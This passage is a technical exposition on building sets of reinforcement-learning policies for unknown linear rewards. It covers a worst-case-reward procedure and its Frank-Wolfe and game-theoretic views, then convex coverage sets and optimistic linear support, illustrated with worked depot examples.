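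The theorem requires the origin to lie outside H, whatever the signs of the features. Once H contains the origin, the worst-case value is 0 and cannot rise, because W includes the zero vector, under which every policy earns 0. If the origin is strictly inside H, the zero vector is the only worst reward. Every policy is optimal for it, so it gives no objective for training another policy.

Stopping here can work well. If the depot records each trip against its quota, which subtracts a constant from each feature, the procedure finds all three policies from any first reward, because the hull contains the origin only when the set includes all three. This removes the dependence on the first reward here, but it does not work in general. With more sites, the procedure would stop as soon as the policies found so far surrounded the origin, and it would miss any remaining corners.

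### The first experiments

Zahavy and colleagues first tested the procedure in a 10×10 grid world. The agent starts in a random cell and can collect items of four classes. Each class has a feature, and a fifth feature marks cells without an item, so the −1/√d limit applies. They trained each policy for 500,000 steps and used another 500,000 to estimate its ψ. The worst-case value rose with each added policy and reached the limit in three iterations. The policies also behaved differently, with one staying in empty cells and another seeking out two of the four classes. The agent earned more under the same rewards when it used the same sets with GPI instead of the set-max rule.

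With ten features, the procedure clearly beat two simple baselines on worst-case value. One baseline trains each policy on a single feature, taking the features in turn, and the other trains each policy on a random reward. This result is expected, because neither baseline optimises for worst-case value.

A comparison on new rewards is more informative. Zahavy and colleagues drew 500 test rewards uniformly from the unit ball and measured the mean value of the set-max policy over them, with 10 seeds for each method. The procedure needed two policies to reach a mean of 0.07, while the baselines needed four. It needed four policies to reach 0.1, while the baselines needed seven and nine.

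A reward and its opposite are equally likely in this test, so any single policy averages about 0, and the whole mean of 0.1 comes from being able to choose among the members. The saving is also substantial if the baselines used the same million steps per policy, because training three to five fewer policies then saves three to five million steps. Zahavy and colleagues found the result a little surprising, because the procedure does not aim at average performance. It is unclear whether the weights were restricted to zero mean, because the figure's caption describes them as regularised, the paper's term for that restriction, while the text describes sampling from the whole ball.

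In the grid world, Zahavy and colleagues did not train an optimal policy for each test reward, so the results do not show how much value the sets missed. They also included neither a method that tries to cover every linear reward nor one that rewards diversity directly. Both would have been stronger baselines than random rewards.

The next experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. The six bodies tested were Acrobot, Cheetah, Fish, Hopper, Pendulum and Walker. The features were the observations of each body's positions and velocities, from 3 numbers for the pendulum to 24 for the walker. Each policy trained for 2 million steps, with 10 seeds for each body. The worst-case value rose as the set grew, and the cheetah, hopper and walker learned various gaits and postures, including some that the paper calls "yoga poses".

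These experiments provide weaker evidence than the grid-world ones. They include no baseline, no test on new rewards, and no results on the suite's standard tasks, such as walking or running. The theorem predicts that worst-case value will increase if the policies are well trained, so the increase mainly confirms that training worked. The plots of ψ show only the seed that ended with the most active policies, which probably makes the sets look more diverse than usual. Positions and velocities can also be negative, so unless the designer shifts them first, the proof of strict improvement applies only while the origin lies outside the hull.

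### Tests by other groups

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, ran the procedure to completion several times, starting with a different reward each time. Their environment is also a 10×10 grid, with red and green items and episodes of 50 steps. They list 13 final sets of one to four policies each, two of which contain the same three policies in a different order. Every set includes the policy that avoids all items, and one set contains only that policy.

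The avoiding policy is the trained counterpart of the robot that stays at the depot, so the worst-case value reaches its maximum of 0 when this policy is added to the set. It comes last in all 13 lists. If the lists give the policies in training order, each run ended when it found this policy, and the other members are those it happened to find earlier.

For this environment, Alver and Precup recommend a pair of policies, each of which collects one colour and avoids the other. Used with GPI, the pair did well on all 17 test rewards. Only four of the 13 final sets contain both policies, though this is not a success rate because Alver and Precup do not report how often each set occurred. The sets built by the procedure did not consistently match the pair on the test rewards. Those rewards exclude cases in which both colours are undesirable, so they do not test the usefulness of the policy that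 avoids both. A designer who expects such cases needs that policy, but adding it should not end the search. The DeepMind group's follow-up also reports that the outcome depends on initialisation.

In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) compared the procedure with their own method, which aims to find an optimal policy for every linear reward. They allowed only non-negative weights that sum to 1 and scored each set of policies by its mean value over test rewards. Many users would want a high mean value, but the procedure optimises value on the worst reward instead. They published their code.

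The clearest result comes from Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine looks for treasure and receives a penalty of 1 for every step. Ten policies, one for each treasure, are optimal for some weighting of treasure against time. Over 30 seeds and 64 test rewards, the procedure learned no new policies after it had solved the task with the lowest optimal value. This happens because treasure never counts against the agent and time always does, so the worst reward for any set of policies puts all the weight on time. The best policy for that reward takes the quickest treasure, and adding it to the set leaves the worst reward unchanged. If training is perfect, the procedure can therefore find at most two of the ten policies when it starts from a random reward.

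The procedure started well in the other two environments. In Four Room, a 13×13 grid with three types of object, it built better sets than its competitors for the first five iterations and then stalled. In Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm with four targets, Alegre and colleagues had to approximate ψ with neural networks. There the procedure led for the first six iterations on hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of feature totals a set covers, but it ended with a suboptimal set for the test rewards. This early lead is less impressive than the one in Four Room because, as Alegre and colleagues caution, a diverse set of poor policies can also have a high hypervolume. In the two grids, the procedure's results also varied more between seeds than those of Alegre and colleagues' own method, which does not start from a random reward.

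These tests support using the procedure when a designer can include only a few policies and the worst reward keeps changing from round to round, because it then finds useful policies quickly. It is unsuitable for deciding when the set is complete.

### Recognising a failed run

The theorems assume that every best response is optimal and that every ψ is exact. In practice, neither is true, and the stopping rule is the part most likely to go wrong as a result.

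Poor training can stop the procedure too early. Suppose the depot's designer has A and B and trains on (−0.66, −0.75), but training fails to find C and returns a policy with ψ = (0.5, 0.6). This policy earns −0.78 under the training reward, less than the −0.668 that A and B already earn, so the procedure stops. An optimal policy can never earn less than an existing member, so if a new policy falls clearly below the worst-case value, training has failed and the designer should repeat it. Alegre and colleagues, in their grid environments, initialise the new policy from the best existing member for w̄. This makes the failure less likely, but the agent may simply keep the old behaviour. A value equal to the worst-case value can mean either that the set is optimal or that training has found nothing new, and training again from a fresh start helps to tell which.

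Errors in ψ can also keep a run going after it should have stopped. Suppose the set contains all three policies and training returns C again, but the estimate of its ψ is now (0.29, 0.30) instead of (0.3, 0.3). The new copy appears to earn −0.417, compared with −0.424 for the original C, so it joins the set. Signs of this problem are a series of tiny gains and several policies in the set with nearly identical ψ. A designer can prevent it by requiring a minimum gain larger than the error in the estimates.

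Errors in estimating ψ also tend to make the reported worst-case value too high, because the calculation favours members whose estimates are too high by chance. Estimating ψ again from new episodes corrects this. Good estimates can require many steps; the grid-world experiment used as many to estimate ψ as it did for training.

Changing the stopping rule can also end a run too early. Alegre and colleagues describe the procedure as stopping when the worst-case value no longer improves from one iteration to the next. For the unit ball, this agrees with the original rule as long as the origin stays outside the hull. It can fail when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For example, a robot might collect glass, metal and paper for a depot, with each site supplying only one material. A set of policies that collects only glass has a worst-case value of 0. Adding a policy for metal leaves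 that value at 0, because the reward may be entirely for paper, so a search that followed this description literally would stop before the robot learned to collect paper. Under the original rule, the search continues if the new policy earns more than the old set under w̄, as it does here. It is unclear whether this difference affected any published comparisons.

A set that depends on one cautious policy is the hardest failure to notice, because every step has worked as intended. The worst reward penalises all the features, so the best response to it collects as little of them as possible, and this policy is the only active one. If the designer then deletes the inactive members, the user has only the cautious policy. To check for this, the designer can train separate policies on a few rewards that users are likely to have and compare each with the best member of the set for that reward.

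## The procedure as a Frank-Wolfe method and as a game

The shortest vector in K limits the worst-case value that any set of policies can have, so building a set for the worst reward is in effect a search for that vector. The procedure that trains each new policy on the current worst reward searches in the same way as a variant of the Frank-Wolfe method. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published that method in 1956 for minimising a function over a convex region. Results on that method show how many policies the procedure may need and how far a set can be from the optimum at any point in the run.

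### Minimising over K by training policies

The task is to minimise f(x) = ½‖x‖² over x in K. The square and the factor ½ do not change which x is best, and they make the gradient of f at x equal to x.

Projected gradient descent, a common method for such problems, takes a step from x in the direction −x, which may leave K, and then projects by moving to the nearest point of K. This is circular here, because the shortest vector is itself the projection of the origin onto K. Zahavy and colleagues call projection prohibitive because K has |A|^|S| corners, but if the designer knows the dynamics, the balance equations for the time shares μ(s,a) describe K compactly. The 100-cell grid with four actions then gives a quadratic program with 400 unknowns and 100 equations, which a standard solver handles easily. Projection becomes impractical when the agent has too many states to list, or can learn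 the dynamics only by acting.

The Frank-Wolfe method needs nothing from K except the solution of linear problems. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point x.
2. Find the point s in K that minimises gradient·s.
3. Move part of the way towards s, to (1 − η)x + ηs, with η between 0 and 1.

The new point is a weighted average of points in K, so it lies in K and needs no projection. For f, the second part maximises (−x)·s, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with weights −x.

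*Robustness of the Frank-Wolfe Method under Inexact Oracles* (Hu, 2026) shows that a projection routine would also have to solve such problems. To find the best policy for a reward w, one can project onto K a point very far from K in the direction w. Even a rough projection gives a point that is almost the farthest in K in that direction. So approximate projection cannot take less computation than accurate linear minimisation on every convex set.

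### The worst-reward loop as fully corrective Frank-Wolfe

Let x be the point closest to the origin in the hull H of the current policies. The worst reward is then w̄ = −x/‖x‖, so finding it amounts to minimising f over H. Training a policy on w̄ solves the Frank-Wolfe linear problem at x. The new policy enlarges H. The procedure is the fully corrective variant of Frank-Wolfe because the next round minimises f over the whole enlarged hull instead of moving part of the way towards the newest point.

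The stopping rules are also equivalent. Frank-Wolfe methods measure progress by the gap g = x·(x − s), which is zero only at the optimum. Under w̄ the new policy earns −x·s/‖x‖ and the old set earns −‖x‖, so the new policy's advantage is g/‖x‖. The procedure stops when this advantage is zero, which happens exactly when g is zero. This assumes, as before, that the origin lies outside H.

The first depot, with ψ_A = (0.8, 0.2), ψ_B = (0.2, 0.8) and ψ_C = (0.6, 0.6), shows what the correction is worth. The shortest vector there is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between A and B, with length 0.707. Suppose each method starts from C, and the first training run, for which A and B tie, returns A. The length of x then develops as follows:

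| Training runs | Plain | Away-step | Fully corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.711 | |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.707 | |

The plain method, which here chooses the best η each time, moves towards A, then B, then A, then B. Each move shrinks C's weight without removing it, and after four runs C still has a weight of 14%. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, describe this zigzag as typical when the solution lies on the boundary.

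The away-step variant can also move directly away from a bad member of the mixture. In the third round it moves away from C until C's weight is zero, and in the fourth it reaches the optimum. The fully corrective variant minimises over the whole triangle as soon as it has B, so it needs only two runs, plus a third to confirm that nothing better exists.

The option to discard inactive policies makes the procedure similar to another algorithm, which Wolfe published in 1976 for finding the shortest vector in a polytope. Wolfe's algorithm first finds the shortest vector in the flat space (a line, a plane and so on) through its current points, allowing negative weights. If that vector lies outside the points' convex hull, the algorithm moves towards it until it reaches the edge of the hull, drops the points whose weight has fallen to zero, and repeats the process.

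At the second depot, after C is added to the set {A, B}, the flat space through the three points is the whole plane, whose shortest vector is the origin. The walk from (0.44, 0.50) towards the origin leaves the triangle through the side between B and C, so A drops out. The shortest vector on the line through B and C lies beyond C, so the next walk ends at C and B drops out too.

Zahavy and colleagues would discard the same two policies here, but they minimise over the full hull first and drop the inactive policies afterwards. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi point out that the two ways of correcting can give different points when more than one member drops out. With d features and the origin outside K, Wolfe's algorithm keeps at most d policies after each correction, because none of its points lies in the flat space through the others.

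### Rates of convergence and the size of the set

Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, proves one bound for the plain and fully corrective variants. After k steps,

f(x) − f* ≤ 2C/(k + 2)

where f* is the minimum and C measures how strongly f curves over the region. For ½‖x‖², C is the squared diameter of K. The error in f therefore falls in proportion to 1/k.

The appendix of the 2021 paper by Zahavy and colleagues misstates this result, giving the number of iterations needed for an ε-optimal solution as O(1/t²), where t is itself the iteration count. The group's earlier paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), correctly states that it takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations to bring an apprentice's features within a distance ε of the expert's. The ε is squared because the bound is on the squared distance.

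For the worst-case value the count is lower if the origin lies outside K. Let x* be the shortest vector. Then

‖x‖ − ‖x*‖ = (‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²)/(‖x‖ + ‖x*‖) ≤ (f(x) − f*)/‖x*‖

so the error in the value also falls in proportion to 1/k, and on the order of 1/ε rounds are enough.

Over a polytope, the improved variants do better. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi prove that the error of the away-step and fully corrective variants, and of Wolfe's algorithm, falls geometrically, by at least a fixed fraction in each useful round. For ½‖x‖² this fraction is one quarter of (width/diameter)², where the width is a measure of how thin the polytope is at its thinnest. The variants compare as follows:

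| Variant | Error in f after t rounds | Policies kept | Work per round besides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | proportional to 1/t | up to t + 1 | one line search |
| Away-step | geometric, at least half the rounds useful | those with positive weight | comparing all members, one line search |
| Fully corrective | geometric, every round useful | all found, or only the active ones | one convex problem over the set |
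| Wolfe's algorithm | geometric, at least half the rounds useful | at most d | a few small linear systems |

A fourth option, the pairwise step, moves weight directly from the worst member to the newest one. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) presents it as a natural improvement on the away step. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi found that it often does better in practice, but could prove only a very loose bound for it because they could not rule out long series of rounds that only swap one member for another.

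Jaggi warns that the fully corrective problem can become as hard as the original one. This matters little for sets of policies, where the correction has d + 1 unknowns and takes far less computation than training. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi recommend doing more work between linear problems when each one takes a lot of computation, and few take as much as training a policy. The 2021 procedure therefore uses a good variant, even though Zahavy and colleagues discuss Frank-Wolfe only as a tool for apprenticeship learning.

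The 2019 paper also states that the plain method would converge geometrically if the gradient never came close to zero. The shortest-vector problem meets this condition whenever the origin lies outside K. But according to Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, the 1966 result behind this claim also requires a region with a curved boundary, which a polytope lacks. At the first depot, the method zigzags even though the gradient there is never shorter than 0.707.

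These guarantees help in comparing variants but are almost useless for planning a run. At the second depot, Jaggi's bound guarantees a worst-case value within 0.01 of the optimum only after more than 500 rounds, and the geometric bound guarantees an improvement of only 1.3% per round. Starting from A, however, the procedure reached the optimum after adding two policies. The geometric rates also depend on K having finitely many corners. With continuous actions, K may be curved, and the width in the bound can then be zero. The 1/k guarantee still holds because it applies to any smooth convex function on a closed and bounded convex region, as *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* (2026) restates.

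Jaggi also gives a lower bound that applies to every variant. Suppose there are d features and d deterministic policies, each spending all its time on a different feature. The shortest mixture of n of these policies has length 1/√n, so a set of n has a worst-case value of −1/√n. With 100 features, a set of 25 policies has a worst-case value of −0.2, while the optimum is −0.1 and requires all 100. In such an environment, any small set of deterministic policies is far from optimal.

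### Bounding the best attainable value

During a run the designer can compute a much tighter bound than the rates provide. The best attainable value, −‖x*‖, is at least the current set's worst-case value and at most what the best response earns under the current worst reward (−‖x*‖ ≤ w̄·x* ≤ w̄·s, where s is the best response's ψ). At the second depot this interval runs from −0.906 to −0.188 for {A} and from −0.668 to −0.423 for {A, B}, and it closes at −0.424 with all three policies. The lower end never falls, but the upper end can rise between rounds, so the designer should keep the lowest upper end seen so far. Similarly, Jaggi's guarantee is that the gap will be small in some round of the run, not necessarily the last.

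This interval is narrower than the one from the standard Frank-Wolfe certificate, f(x) − f* ≤ g, which follows from convexity. For {A, B}, g is 0.163, and the certificate gives an upper bound of −0.346 on the best attainable value. For {A} alone, it gives no upper bound below zero. The direct bound is stronger because it uses the specific form of f, and this adds g²/‖x‖² to the lower bound on ‖x*‖².

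The lower end of the interval requires only accurate estimates of ψ for policies the designer already has, but the upper end is valid only if the new policy is optimal under w̄, which reinforcement learning rarely guarantees. Suppose the designer has A and B, and training returns a policy with ψ = (0.4, 0.4) instead of C. This policy earns −0.564 under w̄, so the designer would conclude that no set can do better than −0.564, although C alone attains −0.424. If the designer can guarantee that the trained policy is within ε of optimal under w̄, adding ε to the upper end makes it valid again. Without such a guarantee, the upper end is only an estimate of what the training algorithm can achieve.

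Such errors need not build up over many rounds. *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* shows that the 1/k rate holds with approximate linear solutions when the permitted error also shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so each policy needs more careful training than the last. With a fixed error, the method still settles near the optimum. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound in which the errors enter as a weighted average, so for a convex f, a shortfall of at most ε in every round adds at most ε to the final error in f, however many rounds there are. If ε is 0.02 under the unscaled reward −x, the second depot's worst-case value ends no lower than about −0.469, compared with an optimum of −0.424.

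The gradient is a mixture of estimated ψ vectors, so errors in ψ affect it. Hu restates a theorem by Freund and Grigas that, for the plain method with shrinking steps, f ends within 2δ of its minimum if the gradient error changes the linear problem by at most δ. The certificate then has to be loosened by δ. At the second depot, an error of 0.01 in each ψ gives a δ of about 0.011. A fully corrective step also favours members whose estimates are too good by chance. The theorem does not cover this effect, so the final estimates still need fresh episodes.

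### Apprenticeship learning and convex objectives

The procedure's closest predecessors are two algorithms that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 for apprenticeship learning. Their agent estimates the expert's features ψ_E and looks for a policy whose ψ is close to ψ_E. If the distance is at most ε, the agent's value differs from the expert's by at most ε under every reward of length 1 or less, so the agent does not need to know the expert's reward.

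Their projection algorithm keeps a mixture x, trains a policy on the reward ψ_E − x, and moves x towards the new policy as far as this reduces the distance to ψ_E. Zahavy and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is the standard Frank-Wolfe method for minimising ½‖x − ψ_E‖², and noted that, despite its name, the algorithm avoids projecting onto K. Setting ψ_E to zero makes the algorithm search for the shortest vector in K.

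Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm looks for the reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, and trains the next policy on that reward. With ψ_E set to zero, this search is exactly the convex problem for the worst reward. The 2021 procedure is thus their maximum-margin algorithm without an expert, and mainly differs in giving the user the policies instead of one mixture. The 2021 paper's remark about "no direct connection" therefore deserves limited weight, since both processes train on the negative of a current mixture and their rewards differ only because they choose the mixture differently.

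The 2019 paper is also one of the few to compare variants with imperfect training. Zahavy and colleagues tested them on a 5×5 grid and a simulated three-lane highway, averaging 10 runs. They learned each policy with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action. Away steps brought the agent's features clearly closer to the expert's than the plain method did. The advantage grew with more training and more episodes for estimating ψ, which suggests that the choice of variant may matter less than the theory predicts in larger problems, where training is less exact. They also calculated how many episodes would preserve the 1/t rate when ψ is estimated from samples. The number grows with (t + 1)², so the ninth round needs 25 times as many as the first.

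The same method works for many other goals. In a convex MDP, the agent minimizes a convex function of its time shares, or maximizes a concave one, rather than optimizing a fixed weighted sum of them. Examples include finding the shortest ψ, imitating an expert, and spreading time evenly over all states. In general, no single reward function can express such a goal, but the gradient at any given mixture provides one, so a series of ordinary training runs can solve the problem.

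Two recent papers apply this idea outside the study of policy sets. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) runs Frank-Wolfe over state visits to maximise a measure of information whose concavity guarantees a global optimum. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) solves each linear problem approximately with a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, and stops when the measured gap falls below a tolerance. A poorly trained network makes the gap look smaller than it is, so this test has the same weakness as the interval's upper end.

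### The same search as a two-player game

The problem is also a zero-sum game in which the designer picks a policy, an adversary picks a reward, and the designer receives w·ψ. In each round of the procedure, the adversary plays optimally against the policies found so far, and the designer then plays a best response. The adversary never needs to randomise, because rewards are linear, so a random choice between two rewards has the same effect on expected value as their average, which is also in the ball because the ball is convex.

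Syed and Schapire applied a game of this kind to apprenticeship learning in 2007. Their reward player adjusts the weights gradually instead of jumping to the worst reward, raising those on features where the apprentice does badly compared with the expert. The policy player answers each reward with an optimal policy, and the algorithm returns an equal mixture of these policies. Zahavy and colleagues reported in 2019 that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for the projection algorithm grows in proportion to the number itself. But gradual adjustment cannot improve on the 1/ε² dependence, whereas away steps reduce it to log(1/ε).

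McMahan, Gordon and Blum had already studied MDPs with adversarial costs in 2003. Their running example is a robot that has to cross an area where an opponent places sensors. Their double oracle method keeps a short list of policies for one player and a short list of cost functions for the other. It solves the small game between the two lists, then adds each player's best response to the other's strategy, and stops when neither player gains from its best response.

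At the second depot, let the weights be non-negative and sum to 1. The method starts with policy A and the reward (1, 0). A is already optimal for glass, but the adversary's best response to A is the reward (0, 1), under which A earns 0.1. The designer responds with B, which earns 0.8 under that reward, so the value of the game lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The game with these two policies and two rewards has a value of 0.473, already the best possible for this region. The method stops without adding C because C would earn only 0.3 and no other reward would give the designer less.

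For the unit ball, the list of rewards is unnecessary because a small convex problem finds the worst reward in the ball directly. Only the policy side needs a training run. When the set of rewards is more complicated, or the adversary must also learn, lists of both policies and rewards are useful. Policy-space response oracles later extended the method to populations of trained agents.

### Why a mixture differs from a set

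Frank-Wolfe and the game both end with a mixture of policies. Like the coin toss at the first depot, this mixture earns as much as the set at the worst reward and usually less at other rewards. The mixture and the set are equal at the worst reward because every policy with positive weight in the shortest mixture earns the same amount there.

When the second depot's set contains A and B, the shortest mixture follows A with probability 0.425 and B with probability 0.575:

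| Reward | Mixture | Best of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst reward, (−0.66, −0.75) | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| Glass only, (1, 0) | 0.440 | 0.900 |
| Metal only, (0, 1) | 0.503 | 0.800 |
| Average over all directions | 0 | 0.338 |

The average for the set is the distance between ψ_A and ψ_B divided by π, so a user who can choose between the two policies gains more when their features are very different. This benefit does not enter f, so the convergence guarantees do not cover it and a correct Frank-Wolfe run may lose it.

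A designer can also turn a mixture into one policy that randomises in each state by averaging the members' time shares μ(s,a). Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved in 2008 that this policy has the same features as the mixture. The single policy needs less storage than a set, but the designer cannot recover the original members from it. A designer who expects to learn the reward before acting should therefore save each policy when its training finishes, including those with zero weight in the final mixture.

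## Covering every linear reward exactly

At the second depot, the search for the shortest vector in K can end with policy C alone, and a user who wants only glass then gets 0.3 instead of 0.9. A designer who can't accept such losses needs a worst-case regret of zero, so the set must contain an optimal policy for every allowed reward. To build it, the designer has to find every corner of K that is the unique optimum for some allowed reward. Most methods for this come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that trade off several rewards at once.

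### The convex coverage set

A convex coverage set (CCS), or cover for short, is a set of policies for which

max over members i of w·ψⁱ = max over x in K of w·x, for every w in W

The policies in an exact cover depend on W, the set of allowed weights. If W is the unit ball, the cover for the second depot needs A, B and C, because each is the only optimal policy for some reward. Multi-objective research usually allows only non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the depot's rewards vary only with w₁, the weight on glass. Policy A then earns 0.1 + 0.8w₁, B earns 0.8 − 0.7w₁, and C always earns 0.3. A and B tie at w₁ ≈ 0.467, where both earn about 0.473. B is best below that weight and A is best above it, so the cover is {A, B}.

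A policy can be a sensible compromise and still not belong to the cover. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate this with a guinea pig that can eat one of four stashes of food in a maze. The stashes contain hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The first stash is best if hay gets more than 60% of the weight in the guinea pig's reward, the second is best if carrot does, and the third is best otherwise. The fourth is never the best choice, although no other stash has at least as much of both foods. It comes closest when hay gets 60% of the weight, where it is worth 0.58 and the first and third stashes are worth 0.60.

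The fourth stash is on the Pareto front, which contains every policy that no other policy can improve on in one feature without doing worse in another. A cover can still leave out policies like the fourth stash when preferences are linear. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination*, applied this idea to problems where many agents must coordinate. Their methods scaled to many more agents than an existing method that computed a Pareto set.

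### Backing up whole hulls

Value iteration, the textbook method for an MDP with known dynamics, repeatedly updates the value of each action in each state. The new value is the reward for the step plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. When w is unknown, there is no single best next action. Barrett and Narayanan's method, convex hull value iteration, therefore stores a set of feature vectors for each state and action instead of one number. An update has four steps:

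1. For each possible next state, merge the sets of all its actions.
2. Drop every vector that is not a corner of the merged set's convex hull, since no reward needs it.
3. Average over the next states. Each choice of one vector per next state gives one average, weighted by the transition probabilities, and the method again keeps only the corners.
4. Multiply the result by γ and add the features collected in this step.

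For any fixed w, taking the best vector from each set reduces this update to ordinary value iteration. Barrett and Narayanan use this fact to prove that the method finds an optimal policy for every w.

In the depot example, suppose the weights are non-negative and every set starts with only the zero vector. With the factor 1 − γ = 0.1 included, the first round gives (0.09, 0.01) for a trip to A and (0.01, 0.08) for a trip to B, and C is dropped. The second round has four possible pairs of trips. Going to A twice gives (0.171, 0.019), and going to B twice gives (0.019, 0.152). The two mixed pairs give (0.099, 0.082) and (0.091, 0.089), which are dropped because they lie on the line segment between the first two vectors. Every later round keeps two vectors, and after 44 rounds both are within 1% of ψ_A and ψ_B.

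Computation grows quickly with the number of features and the number of vectors per set. If each set has n vectors, adding two sets gives n² candidates, and finding the hull of m points in d dimensions can take time proportional to m^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The method can therefore take n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as long as ordinary value iteration. With ten vectors per set, that is a factor of 10,000 for four features and 100 million for eight. Barrett and Narayanan suggest using about five features at most, although faster hull algorithms exist for two and three. Restricting W also reduces the computation. They estimate that requiring one weight to be positive halves the hull computation on average, so requiring all d to be positive divides it by 2^d.

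The test problem's three features are two resources that a robot carries home and a penalty for enemy attacks. For non-negative weights, the cover has six policies. One fetches only the second resource and avoids both enemy cells, while another fetches both resources and walks through both enemy cells. Someone choosing weights by hand could easily miss some of the six.

Brantley and colleagues apply the same idea, using what they call successor feature sets, to problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. Their update also works on whole convex sets. They prove that it is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two sets by at least a fixed factor, so the sets converge. Since the sets include the interior of K, the agent can also use them to match a given vector of feature totals, as in apprenticeship learning.

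The exact sets can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. A plan consists of a first action and a follow-up plan for each observation the agent might receive. With four actions and two possible observations, there are 4 one-step plans, 4 × 4² = 64 two-step plans and 4 × 64² = 16,384 three-step plans. Many of these plans may not be corners, but the algorithm has to rule them out.

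Brantley and colleagues avoid this growth by choosing a list of directions in advance and keeping only the farthest point in each. They tested this on an 18×18 grid and on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Some error remained in directions outside the list, however long the algorithm ran. Adding directions reduced this error, but problems with more features needed more directions. The method also requires an accurate model of the dynamics, as convex hull value iteration does in its basic form.

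### Optimistic linear support

A designer without a model can build the cover one policy at a time, training each with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Roijers's optimistic linear support (OLS) chooses the reward for each training run.

Only a few of the infinitely many possible rewards need checking. The plot of the current set's value against w₁ consists of straight stretches, one for each member that is best somewhere. The corner weights are the kinks between stretches, where two members tie, and the two ends of the plot. The optimal value is the maximum of many straight lines, so its plot can only bend upwards. On any one stretch, the set's regret is this upward-bending curve minus a straight line, so it is largest at one of the stretch's ends. The set's worst-case regret therefore occurs at a corner weight. The same argument works with more features, where the stretches become flat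 regions and the corner weights are the regions' corners.

Alegre and colleagues credit this theorem to Cheng, who proved it in 1988 while studying partially observable MDPs, in which the agent knows only the probability of being in each state. The theorem also applies here because reward weights can be treated like those probabilities. Barrett and Narayanan compare an agent with unknown weights to one with a hidden state that never changes.

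OLS works as follows:

1. Put the extreme weights, which give one feature a weight of 1 and the others 0, into a queue with the highest priority.
2. Take the weight with the highest priority, train a policy on it and estimate the policy's ψ.
3. If ψ is new, add the policy to the set. Delete from the queue every weight at which the new policy beats the old set, and compute the corner weights that the new policy creates.
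4. For each new corner weight, compute an upper bound on what any policy could earn there. Its priority is this bound minus what the set already earns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

The upper bound in step 4 comes from a linear program:

maximise w·x over all vectors x, subject to w′·x ≤ v(w′) for every weight w′ already used in training

Here v(w′) is the set's value at w′. If training was perfect, no policy can earn more than v(w′) at w′, so every vector in K meets these conditions. Vectors outside K may meet them too, which makes the bound optimistic.

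At the depot with three sites, training on (1, 0) gives A and training on (0, 1) gives B. The only new corner weight is (0.467, 0.533), where the set earns 0.473. The linear program's only constraints are that no policy collects more than 0.9 kg of glass or 0.8 kg of metal per trip, so it allows for a policy that collects both amounts, which would earn 0.847. The third training run finds nothing better than A and B, the queue is empty, and OLS returns {A, B}.

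Worst-case value over the unit ball led to the opposite choice, C alone. With non-negative weights, the worst-reward procedure would also find A and B at this depot. The two methods differ once there are more sites. Suppose that site E opens with 0.6 kg of glass and 0.55 kg of metal per trip, and site F with 0.8 kg and 0.35 kg. OLS then runs as follows:

| Run | Weights (glass, metal) | Set's value before | Upper bound | Best policy | Its value |
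|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | – | A | 0.900 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.100 | – | B | 0.800 |
| 3 | (0.467, 0.533) | 0.473 | 0.847 | E | 0.573 |
| 4 | (0.600, 0.400) | 0.580 | 0.655 | F | 0.620 |
| 5 | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.567 | 0.638 | B or E | 0.567 |
| 6 | (0.714, 0.286) | 0.671 | 0.700 | A or F | 0.671 |
| 7 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.575 | 0.585 | E or F | 0.575 |

After run 3, the corner weights are (0.6, 0.4), where A and E tie, and (0.333, 0.667), where B and E tie. The bounds allow a gain of up to 0.075 at the first and 0.071 at the second, so OLS trains on the first and finds F. The last three runs find no new policies, but they prove that the cover is complete.

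Starting from glass, the worst-reward procedure also finds A, B and E. The set's value is then lowest at the weights (0.333, 0.667), where no policy improves on B and E. The procedure checks only this lowest point, whereas OLS checks every kink, so it stops without finding F. A user with the weights (0.6, 0.4) then earns 0.58 instead of 0.62.

The designer can also stop OLS early. After run 5, the remaining bounds limit any further gain to at most 0.029. Regret is largest at a corner weight, so the set's worst-case regret is also at most 0.029. Stopping there saves two of the seven training runs.

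### Successor features and OLS

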